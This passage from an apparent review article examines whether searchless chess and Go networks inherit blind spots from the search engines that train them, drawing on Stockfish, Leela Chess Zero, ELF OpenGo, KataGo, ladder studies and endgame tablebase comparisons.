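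The network also switches plans in won positions, which can turn a win into a draw or even a loss if it happens often enough. In one game, the smallest student could force mate in three moves but played a line that took five, and it might have switched to yet another plan on the next turn. Stockfish reports how many moves away a mate is, but the researchers converted every mate to a win percentage of 100, which erased the difference between faster and slower mates. They also sorted the win percentages into 128 intervals, which has a similar effect because any advantage above roughly 13 pawns falls into the top one. This fault therefore comes from converting the scores, not from the search. As a remedy, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves when the best five all exceed 99 per cent.

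Tactical blunders account for most of the student's losses to other programs. In one game it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White replied with a quiet pawn advance to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to take it. A quiet pawn move also trapped the bishop in Berliner's example, but there the danger lay beyond the program's 3-ply search limit. Here the whole sequence takes four plies, and a 50-millisecond Stockfish search normally looks much further than that, so the student almost certainly didn't inherit this mistake from Stockfish.

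Chess masters who reviewed the games also found that the student tends to sacrifice material for an attack, sometimes without justification. In one position it gave up a rook for a knight and rated Black as better, while Stockfish rated White as better. The masters agreed with Stockfish, and on the next move the student did too. Playing one more move corrected its evaluation, much as searching one more ply can correct a horizon error, although the student was not searching.

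The smallest student also dropped from 2054 to 1539 Elo in Fischer random chess, where the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order. The training games all began from the standard position, so unfamiliar positions are enough to explain the drop, even if the teacher had no flaws.

Two possible inherited errors remain untested. One comes from Stockfish's cache, which stores results from earlier searches. The researchers did not clear it between the moves of a position, so moves searched later could reuse those results and got more accurate scores than moves searched first. If the same kinds of moves always came first, the student network could have learned that bias, because a consistent error would not average out during training as scattered errors tend to.

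The other involves fortresses, positions in which the side with less material can hold a draw because the opponent has no way to break in. A search that relies heavily on material scores the position as an advantage at every depth it reaches and may never detect that the advantage cannot be turned into a win. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, the engine evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". Stockfish 16 may therefore have labelled many fortresses as winning, and a student network that copied those labels would misjudge them too.

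*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a differently trained network that passed one such test. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. Without search, it found the only drawing move in a fortress position and evaluated the position as drawn. Leela's value networks learn from the final results of games, and a game with a fortress would end in a draw. This result is what one would expect if the training target made the difference, but a single example cannot establish that it did.

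### How Stockfish trains its own evaluation network

Stockfish has itself used a student network since 2020, when it adopted NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that Yu Nasu had developed for shogi (Japanese chess). The network scores the leaves of an alpha-beta search. It is small and recalculates only what a move has changed, so it can score millions of positions a second.

Stockfish's developers trained its network on the scores of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", according to *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The search that produced those scores used the old handwritten evaluation formula. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network was about 93 Elo stronger than the version with the formula. A depth-limited search can thus train a network that evaluates positions better than the search's own formula, because each training score includes several plies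 of lookahead. During play, the engine uses the network inside a search, which can correct some of the network's mistakes.

The developers do not train on every position. The instructions for the training program, *nnue-pytorch*, describe an option that skips positions where the king is in check or the best move is a capture. Tomasz Sobczyk, who helped start the program, explained why in a forum thread, *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?* (nkg114mc, 2022). The filter removes 20 to 40 per cent of the data, and he recalled that networks trained without it were about 100 Elo weaker. The user who started the thread had seen a loss of 60 to 80 Elo with a simpler evaluation.

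The engine's quiescence search plays out captures before the network scores a position, so the network mostly has to score calm positions. If a rook is about to be captured, the correct score depends on the exact sequence of captures. A small network cannot compute that sequence in one pass, so training on such positions forces it to guess.

Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) report in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* that when they trained a Chinese chess engine on unfiltered data, training sometimes failed to converge, and the engine could sacrifice pieces for no reason or miscount material. This can happen even when the teacher's scores are correct, because the score of a position with a hanging rook is hard for the student to fit.

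Their filter is stricter than Stockfish's. It discards a position if the king is in check, if quiescence search changes the static score by more than 60 hundredths of a pawn, or if a full search changes it by more than 70. If the 4-ply teacher labels the position with the trapped queen, for example, Stockfish's simpler rule keeps it because White is not in check and the teacher's preferred move, a pawn check, is not a capture. The student then learns a score of −2 where the true value is −9. The stricter filter drops the position because the static score is 0 and the search changes it by two pawns. Stockfish's check extensions would solve this example, but neither filter removes a calm position if the trouble lies beyond the search and the score has barely moved.

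Tan and Watkinson Medina also described a blind spot that disappeared. Their old engine, which scored pieces by type and square, regularly fell for openings in which the opponent gives up four pawns for a mating attack. They wrote that the engine with the trained network "has no such blindspots", and it won 65 per cent of its games against the old version. The claim is encouraging but hard to check, because they did not report how often either engine fell for the trap or specify the search that produced the training scores.

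Stockfish's developers later tightened their own filter. An update recorded in Xu's *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (2022) ran a 6-ply search on about half of one dataset and discarded positions where either of the two best moves was a capture. A later update, NextChessMove's *Update default net to nn-60fa44e376d9.nnue*, also skipped positions from the first 28 plies of each game.

Stockfish's developers trained the Stockfish 14 network on billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish. By 2026, they were training Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Any blind spots that today's Stockfish network has inherited may therefore come from Leela rather than from an earlier alpha-beta search.

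### Longer searches did not make clearly better students

If the teacher's horizon were the main limit on the student, giving the teacher more time should help. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a network of 9 million parameters and a million games:

| Teacher's time per score | Puzzles solved | Agreement with that teacher's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 84.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 s | 85.4% | 62.5% |
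| 0.2 s | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 s | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Ten times as much search made no clear difference. The test used 1,000 puzzles, so chance alone could move each result by about a percentage point. The last column can't be used to rank the students, because each was compared with a different teacher.

The student disagreed with its teacher on more than a third of moves, whichever teacher it had, which suggests that its own limits mattered more than the teacher's. But these puzzles again favour the short search, which already solves nearly all of them. Longer searches might have removed errors in positions such as fortresses without the experiment detecting it. The researchers also did not repeat the experiment with the 270-million-parameter network, which could have made better use of more accurate scores.

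Longer searches may even produce weaker networks. In another forum thread, *Games for Training NNUE?* (Schröder and Stanback, 2023), Andrew Grant reported that his strongest networks came from searches of 40,000 positions per move, and that searches of 80,000 produced weaker ones. He thought the longer searches were "too accurate" to train on. A plausible explanation is that deeper scores depend more on tactics that a small network cannot represent, so the extra accuracy acts like noise in training. But Grant did not say whether the two datasets were the same size, and this was one programmer's experience with one engine.

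Other developers also chose short searches. In the same thread, John Stanback said he searched 35,000 positions per score for his engine Wasp. The instructions for *nnue-pytorch* recommended scores from 9-ply searches, and the dataset names in Xu (2023), *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726*, suggest searches of only 5,000 positions. Short searches leave more time to score a wider variety of positions.

### Searchless chess in 2025 and 2026

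Researchers have continued to train networks on Stockfish's choices, as in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which used Stockfish 17. However, the strongest searchless networks now learn from Leela. *Chessformer* (2026) distilled Leela into a network of 191 million parameters that chooses moves without a tree search. Leela's training games come from self-play with MCTS, so Leela's teacher improved over time, unlike the one Ruoss and colleagues used.

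*CHSM8* (2026) rated several searchless models by their results against Stockfish. The DeepMind students scored 2403, 2584 and 2505 in order of size, so the middle one outscored the largest. The strong searchless models, including these students, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, ranged from about 2230 to 2580. Matilda, a system that adds a 12-ply Stockfish search, reached 3009.

These networks' strength against human players is less certain. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applied the label "grandmaster-level" to a Leela network that won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider the label premature. Apart from those five games, the evidence from human opponents comes from online blitz, and nobody has tested these networks in long tournament games.

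Miłosz and colleagues also argue that training a network to copy a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. The search's visit counts only roughly indicate the best move for a player that cannot search afterwards, and a network playing without search reaches positions unlike those it trained on. They therefore trained the strongest Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. They added a penalty to discourage it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising.

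After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles solved in a set of 100,000 rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and accuracy on mates in four moves rose from 77 to 81 per cent. Playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Training on puzzles alone produced larger tactical gains but lowered playing strength by about 260 Elo, so puzzle scores are an unreliable measure of how well a student plays.

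In 71 per cent of the puzzles the original network failed, the winning move was its second choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) attributes failures of this kind to learned preferences that override the network's own lookahead. The further training could raise a winning move to first choice if it was already near the top, but it recovered none that the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

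## Ladders in Go: long forced sequences learned late and imperfectly

In the chess experiments, the teacher solved nearly every test position, so it made few errors that the student could inherit. Ladders in Go are a better test case because the search gets them wrong. A ladder is a chase across the board that can last about 60 plies, and its result may depend on a single distant stone. Human beginners learn to read ladders early, but programs that beat top professionals have misjudged them.

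### How a ladder works

A Go player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are the group's liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, and the defender adds a stone to it, which gives it two liberties. The attacker fills one, putting the group back in atari, and the defender has to extend again. The chase zigzags across the board, moving one step diagonally every four plies. At the edge, extending no longer gains a liberty, and the attacker captures the group.

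If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. Starting a broken ladder is usually a serious mistake because it leaves the attacker with a long line of weak stones. Running from a working ladder is just as bad for the defender, since every added stone will also be lost.

People can read this far ahead because nearly every move is forced, so they follow one line of 60 positions rather than a branching tree. Some use a shortcut instead of reading the whole line. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread started by MikeKyle, one player describes checking only for stones in a diagonal band six points wide.

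MCTS adds one new position per simulation, so it needs at least 60 simulations along a single line to reach the end of a 60-ply ladder. If the search stops partway, it has to rely on the network's estimate of an unfinished ladder.

### The ELF OpenGo study

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) built *ELF OpenGo*, an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, at Facebook. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. For the main study, they trained a new network from scratch. They used 2,000 graphics processors to generate about 20 million self-play games, with 1,600 simulations per move.

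DeepMind had noticed that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in its training. To study this in detail, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where an early version of their program had played. They took the decisive position from each game, added its rotations and reflections, and measured how often the program made a ladder mistake at each stage of training.

The mistake rate fluctuated considerably, but it generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, stayed constant. The researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth after 500,000 training steps and again after a million. Each time, mistakes became more common before the program recovered. It was still making them late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

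The 1,600-simulation results are evidence about the teacher, because the search that produced the training targets used the same number of simulations. That search made ladder mistakes, and the improvement at 6,400 simulations suggests that some of them came from stopping too early. But Tian and colleagues did not report how the raw policy handled the same positions, so their results cannot show which mistakes the student copied.

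The search is a less likely cause of the rise after each learning-rate cut, because its budget did not change. More likely, the network became worse at ladders and guided the search less well. The researchers also stopped and restarted the training system at each cut, so the lower learning rate may not be the only cause.

### Explanations based on the search and on the network

In a blog post about the project, Facebook AI (2019) partly blamed the search. Even if each correct move in a ladder has a high probability, the search is unlikely to pick all of them in a row. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being picked, the chance of picking them all is about 21 per cent for 30 moves and 5 per cent for 60. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since MCTS repeatedly revisits and extends promising lines, but it explains why long ladders are harder than short ones.

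Tian and colleagues instead suspected that convolutional networks "lack the right inductive bias" for ladders, meaning that their design makes such patterns hard to learn. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. In networks of this type, each block of layers passes information at most two points in any direction, so information about a stone at one edge must pass through nine blocks to affect a move at the opposite edge. ELF OpenGo's network had 20 blocks, which was enough, but it also had to learn which stones mattered across a long stretch of empty board. The researchers thought that it memorised particular situations instead. If so, the error arose in the network's own learning and was not inherited from the search it was trained to imitate.

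Self-play may add another problem, which MikeKyle's thread also discusses. If neither player can judge a ladder, its result is close to random, and the network learns little from it.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of network design without a search teacher in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, while the other included three transformer blocks, which let each point on the board draw directly on every other point. They then froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder.

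The convolutional network was right 59 per cent of the time and the mixed network 80 per cent. Both had learned from human games, so a search horizon cannot explain the difference. The test shows that network design alone can make ladders hard to learn, but not that this was ELF OpenGo's main problem. ELF's network was twice as deep, and detecting information inside a network is different from testing the moves it plays.

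*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) compared a Go network trained by imitation with one trained by reinforcement learning. Of the four patterns tested, ladders were the hardest to detect in both networks, but they were easier to detect in the reinforcement learning network. The imitation network also often misplayed ladders, although this was only an informal observation. This suggests that self-play training is not the main source of the weakness, since the reinforcement learning network should otherwise have been the worse of the two.

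### Larger networks and broken ladders

Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, also trained with up to 1,600 simulations per move. Go players recalled that it tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they didn't. If the search budget alone determined the errors, both programs should have erred in the same direction.

One contributor to MikeKyle's thread traced Leela Zero's preference to the way the project chose new networks. The project played test matches between the old and new networks and readily stopped a match if the early results favoured one side, which gave an advantage to networks that won quickly, often through ladders.

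A forum user, xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven Leela Zero networks, from early to recent, with 2,000 simulations each. In one position, White could start a ladder that a black stone in the far corner would break:

| Network | Blocks | Prior of the ladder move | Simulations spent on it | Avoided the ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | Yes |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | Yes |
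| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | Yes |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | No |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | No |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | No |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | Yes |

Network 45 seems to have avoided the ladder by luck, because it chose the same alternative move when the ladder worked. Networks 57 and 91 rejected the ladder after searching the sequence to its end, so 2,000 simulations were enough to find the right answer.

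The middle networks failed because their searches stopped following the ladder too soon. Network 116 gave Black's attempt to escape a prior of only 6 per cent, and the search spent 34 simulations on it. These followed the ladder partway, to a position that the network scored as 79 per cent in White's favour. That misjudgement led the search to abandon the escape before it reached the ladder breaker.

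A search like this would also produce a bad training target. With network 157, 99 per cent of the simulations went to the broken ladder, so training on that result would have raised the network's prior above the existing 93 per cent. The middle networks also had trouble with the same ladder from Black's side, so a self-play opponent might not have exploited the mistake. A ladder error could plausibly pass from search to network and back in this way, but xela did not check whether such positions occurred in the training games.

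If the loop reinforced the error, the effect was not permanent. Network 258 gave the ladder move a prior of 3 per cent and rejected it after almost no search. Its size may explain this, but it had also trained for longer, and Leela Zero's training data at times included games by ELF OpenGo networks. The test covered only one broken ladder. Another user suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to check whether the network was responding to the ladder's path or had only learned that a stone in that corner usually helps.

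A later network, number 266, failed a related test in xela's thread. The user ez4u set up a working ladder and then added a black stone that broke it. Leela Zero recommended a reply for White that did not restore the ladder. Only three of 1.3 million simulations explored Black's escape. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances dropped within 2,000 simulations. The search could read the ladder once the escape had been played, but the prior had directed almost all earlier simulations to other moves.

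### How Leela Zero judges ladders without search

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) investigated how Leela Zero's raw policy recognises a broken ladder. The test used 50 pairs of boards, with a ladder breaker on one board in each pair. The network gave the move that continued the ladder an average probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it.

To find the parts responsible, Du ran the network on a board without a breaker and replaced some of its internal values with those from the matching board with a breaker. Each layer has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Replacing channel 118 in only the first five layers produced 79.9 per cent of the full effect of adding a breaker, measured in log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7 per cent.

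The network therefore evaluates the ladder about as early as information from the breaker can reach the relevant move. Some channels that appeared to play the ladder out did not affect the decision. Du concluded that the network relies on simple heuristics and does not search internally.

These heuristics are narrow. Channel 118 reacts almost the same way when a stone is moved so that there is no longer a ladder. The network also seems to have a separate breaker detector for each of the four diagonal directions, even though the rules of Go are the same in all of them. This fits Tian and colleagues' suspicion that such networks learn ladders piece by piece.

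Du used ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network judged longer and shorter ones much less well. Du thought it had trouble with long ladders because they were rare in the training games, since good players seldom play a ladder out. An inherited horizon should instead make long ladders easier, because a ladder that has already run halfway across the board leaves fewer moves to read. The failures on long ladders therefore seem to come from gaps in the training data, while those on short ladders could have either cause.

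### KataGo's ladder inputs

KataGo, another open-source Go program, avoids much of the problem by working out ladders outside the network. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists 18 input grids that describe each point on the board. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. A fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. The original AlphaGo also received the outcome of a ladder search as an input, according to a passage from its paper quoted in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, but AlphaGo Zero did not.

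KataGo's network receives ladder information as input for every position it evaluates, so the search does not have to read the same ladder again in each variation. A 15-block KataGo network handled ez4u's position in 252 simulations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which documents other weaknesses in KataGo, lists ladders as a known problem that these inputs solved.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs and two small endgame optimisations, training took about 1.55 times as much computation to reach the same strength. But the removed inputs also included liberty counts and areas safe from capture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the ladder inputs.

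The ladder inputs also don't show where the original errors came from. They suggest that a network can use a ladder's result when given it, and that the hard part is working out the result. But the same network is both the student and the guide for the next search, so the inputs help it in both roles at once. Separating the two explanations would require giving the ladder results to the search but not to the student.

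The inputs also do not prevent every ladder error. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a thread started by sunshower, a later KataGo network recommended a losing move after more than 500,000 simulations because it relied on a ladder that did not work. Wu, who posts as lightvector, replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder. The last network from an earlier KataGo training run had judged the same ladder correctly, so the error apparently arose in the later run.

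## Chess and Go endgames checked against exact solutions

The ladder tests covered only a few hand-picked positions. Chess endgames with few pieces allow a much larger check, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position. Researchers at the University of Alberta used these results to count the mistakes of a raw policy and of the search it guides. The search avoids nearly all of the policy's mistakes in chess, but far fewer in a set of difficult Go endgame puzzles.

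### Tablebases and decision depth

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of every position with a certain set of pieces under perfect play. Programmers build it by retrograde analysis, which Plaat describes as working backwards from the end of the game. The program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player who is mated. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

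Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In February 2026, Lichess announced a partial tablebase for eight pieces. It covers endings in which two opposing pawns block each other. These make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to give each position a decision depth. In a won position, this is the number of plies to checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the largest number of plies to checkmate after any of the losing moves, with the same style of play. If Black has three losing moves, which lose in 15, 15 and 17 plies, the decision depth is 17.

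Decision depth usually overstates how far a program must search. It counts all the way to checkmate, but a program can often recognise a win much earlier, for instance when it captures a queen.

### Leela's mistakes with and without search

Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with the strongest network of its T60 training run as of May 2021. They covered three three-piece endgames and six four-piece endgames in which each side has two pieces and either can win, leaving out positions where every move leads to the same result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win still counted as correct.

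With three pieces, the raw policy made 5 mistakes in about 54,000 positions, and a search of 400 simulations made none. The four-piece endgames were harder:

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Raw policy | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
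| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| **Total** | **20,633,233** | **47,581** | **714** | **249** | **89** |

The column for 800 simulations matters most here because that search resembles the teacher. Haque (2021), in a thesis that extends the paper, notes that Leela's self-play training also used 800 simulations per move. The search made 249 mistakes, and the raw policy made 47,581. Even if the policy also made all 249 of the search's mistakes, the search found a correct move in about 99.5 per cent of the positions where the policy did not.

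The comparison is imperfect because the finished network guided the search in the test, while earlier, weaker networks guided it in training. Haque also tested one of those earlier networks, taken from the same run after only 60 updates. With 800 simulations, it made about 116,000 mistakes in the four-piece endgames. The finished network made fewer than half as many without any search, so most of the early teacher's mistakes did not last. The finished network was also larger, which may explain part of the improvement.

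Some of the remaining 47,581 mistakes could still date from that early period. If a position that the early search misjudged never came up again in training, nothing would have corrected the policy. Haque did not compare the two sets of mistakes position by position.

Leela's training may also have used information from outside search. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) describes a trial in which the server checked finished self-play games against a tablebase. If a game had reached a tablebase position, the server replaced the recorded result with the tablebase's result for the positions leading up to it. If the developers did the same for the 2021 network, its value targets would have been more accurate than self-play alone could provide, but its policy targets would still have come from search.

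### Mistakes at shallow and great depths

Haque and colleagues then sorted the mistakes by decision depth. In queen against rook, the 400-simulation search made mistakes only at high decision depths. In their talk on this research, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues put the threshold at about 35 plies. The raw policy also made mistakes at low depths, including in some positions only a few plies from a win.

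The policy's error rate depended more on how common a depth was than on the depth itself. It made mistakes more often at depths with few positions in the tablebase. The search showed no such relationship. Draws in queen against rook show a similar pattern. They make up only 3.4 per cent of that endgame, and the policy erred in 2 per cent of them, compared with 0.15 per cent of the wins.

Leela's policy makes mistakes at low depths, whereas a student that had inherited its teacher's horizon would be reliable there and unreliable at high depths. The search solves the positions where these shallow mistakes occur, so it cannot be their source. More likely, such positions seldom occur in training, so the network has few chances to learn them.

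However, Haque and colleagues counted how common each depth was in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and left a count of the training positions to future work. The two distributions may differ considerably, because a tablebase includes every legal arrangement of the pieces, even those unlikely to arise in a game. The pattern for the search also has exceptions, as some of its mistakes in the endgames of queen against queen and in those of pawn against queen were at low depths.

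Inheritance is a more plausible explanation for the mistakes at high depths, because the policy and the search often both fail there. In one position, White has a pawn on c7, one step from promotion, and Black's rook is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5 but only draws by moving it to c3.

| King move | Result | Prior | Value network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | Draw | 0.323 | 0.914 |
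| d3 | Win | 0.284 | 0.850 |
| d5 | Win | 0.278 | 0.386 |

The estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The raw policy plays the king to c3. The search chooses the same move until about 12,000 simulations, when it switches to a winning move. If this position had come up in training, an 800-simulation search would have given the wrong move the largest share of the policy target.

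An inherited error would look like this, but the network may instead have caused the search's mistake. The search relies on the network's values, which favour the wrong move.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later tested the training target directly, using chess puzzles that a newer Leela network failed even though one of its inner layers had already ranked the right move first. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, about half of those within two moves. The researchers ran Leela's self-play search on each puzzle with the original training settings. On average, 93.1 per cent of the simulations went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

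Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solution. The researchers think the positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network applied a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. The test favours the search somewhat, because many of the puzzles were chosen so that the network could find the later moves once the first had been played. Even so, as in the endgame results, the student fails in positions that its teacher solves easily.

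### Searches that reject a correct move

In a few positions, the raw policy was right and the search was wrong. In one, White has a king on c5 and a queen on g1, and Black has a king on a7 and a queen on a8. The white king stands between the white queen and the black king, so moving it off the diagonal gives check. White wins by moving the king to b5 but only draws by moving it to d6.

The policy gives the winning move a probability of 0.0728 and the drawing move 0.0702. The value network rates the drawing move slightly higher, at 0.2834 against 0.2707. Early in the search, the positions that follow the drawing move also score better, so a search of 400 simulations selects it. As the search goes deeper, the positions after the winning move score higher, and searches of 800 and 1,600 simulations select the winning move.

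The policy's lead in this position is only a quarter of a percentage point, so it may have been right by luck. But the position shows that a search can overrule a correct policy when the value network misjudges the positions the search reaches.

A second example is closer to a true horizon effect. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 draws. The policy gives the pawn push a slightly higher probability than the king move, 0.356 against 0.348, but every search of up to 1,600 simulations chooses the king move.

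After the pawn push, both sides race to promote. Each has a new queen by ply 10, and the position still looks level. White then gives three checks. The third, at ply 15, forces the black king to step aside, and White takes the black queen behind it on the same row. The value network's score for White is below 0.2 at the start of this line and above 0.99 after the third check. The search reaches that point after about 2,200 simulations and plays the pawn push from 2,700 onwards. Although the decision depth is 33, seeing 15 plies ahead is enough for the search to choose the pawn push.

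An 800-simulation teacher would mark the king move as best here, and a student that copied it would learn a horizon error. Leela's policy had not learned this error. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions, 17 of them pawn against pawn, in which the policy was right and search was wrong at all three budgets. A student therefore does not always copy its teacher's error, although such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training games.

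### Endgames with five pieces

Haque also tested one five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). It has more than 120 million legal positions, so she randomly sampled 1 per cent of them and kept the 830,716 in which the choice of move could change the result.

| Player | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
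| 400 simulations | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 simulations | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 simulations | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

The policy's overall error rate was eight times its rate with four pieces. The search at the training budget made 2.8 per cent as many mistakes as the policy, up from 0.5 per cent with four pieces. The proportion of errors that teacher and student could share may therefore grow as positions become more complex. But Haque chose this endgame for its difficulty, and one endgame is not enough to establish a trend.

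Depth alone did not make a position hard. The longest win in this endgame takes 131 plies, yet the raw policy chose a winning move and the search ranked it first from the start.

More search also made one decision worse. In a position with a decision depth of 43, the policy and the first 36 simulations favoured a winning rook move. At simulation 37, the search switched to a drawing king move, and later to a different one. It returned to a winning move only after 80,187 simulations, a hundred times the training budget.

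Haque described this as a local case of search pathology, in which looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) traces the idea to studies of artificial games in the 1980s. Later research found that the problem is worst when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function can return only a few different scores. It is uncommon in real games, although it occurs in some parts of chess.

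### Leela and Stockfish compared

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared late-2022 versions of the two engines on 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. Leela was better in most of the four-piece endgames, and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones. Both engines made far fewer mistakes with a 400-node search, which was tested on four sets of won or drawn positions from three of the endgames.

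The comparison cannot show what either network learned from its teacher, because the networks differ in size, design and training data. Stockfish's network also evaluates positions rather than proposing moves, so playing without search is further from its intended use. The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, which may have added mistakes because Stockfish can lower its strength by sometimes playing weaker moves.

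With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish made few mistakes, but the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of them, compared with 57.5 per cent of the positions it played correctly. Stockfish's training filter may explain this weakness, since it skips positions where the best move is a capture. If so, the weakness comes from a gap in the training data and could arise even if the teacher's scores were accurate. However, the filter cannot fully explain the pattern, because in six of the seven other endgames of this kind, attacked pawns were less common among Stockfish's mistakes than among its correct moves.

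### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up during the game and the number of positions does not shrink as it does in chess. But late in a game, safe stones often divide the board into small areas that no longer affect one another. A solver can analyse each area separately and then work out the order in which to play them. For each move, it calculates the incentive, a measure of how much the move improves the player's position. If one move's incentive is better than all the others, that move is optimal. Otherwise the solver runs a minimax search over the best candidates. It can solve endgames that last more than 60 moves.

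In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test a 2023 version of KataGo. They started with 22 puzzles from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even the smallest mistake loses the game. The solver needs clearer borders between areas than these puzzles have, so they also used a modified version of each puzzle with clearer borders and the same values. They made two easier sets, one by playing out some of the modified puzzles and the other by simplifying one of them.

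They tested a strong network with 18 blocks and a weak one with 6, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Positions | Number | Weak policy | Weak, 100 visits | Strong policy | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
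| Simplified versions of puzzle C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, whereas most of the puzzles have only one or two.

On the original Go puzzles, the strong policy failed about 9 times in 22, and a 100-visit search still failed about 6 times. The search could therefore share up to 63 per cent of the policy's mistakes. In Leela's four-piece endgames, the corresponding figure with 400 simulations was 1.5 per cent. The Go puzzles are deliberately difficult and the search on them was shorter, but the results show that a policy and its search can share many errors.

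Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. Success on the puzzles rose steadily with the weak network but reached only about 60 per cent. With the strong network, it rose at first and then fell. Husna and Müller concluded that in several puzzles KataGo found the right move largely by chance. Each set has 22 puzzles, so a single puzzle changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and the fall is weak evidence that long searches are harmful in general.

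In the modified version of puzzle C.11, searching longer can make KataGo's choice worse. The winning moves are G13, L4, P9 and Q17. At first, the search spends fewer visits on these than on the losing moves. After 1,600 visits, the value of P9 rises and KataGo chooses it. With more visits, the value falls again and KataGo switches to C5, which loses. KataGo gives the losing moves high win rates throughout, so the search cannot reliably separate them from the winning ones.

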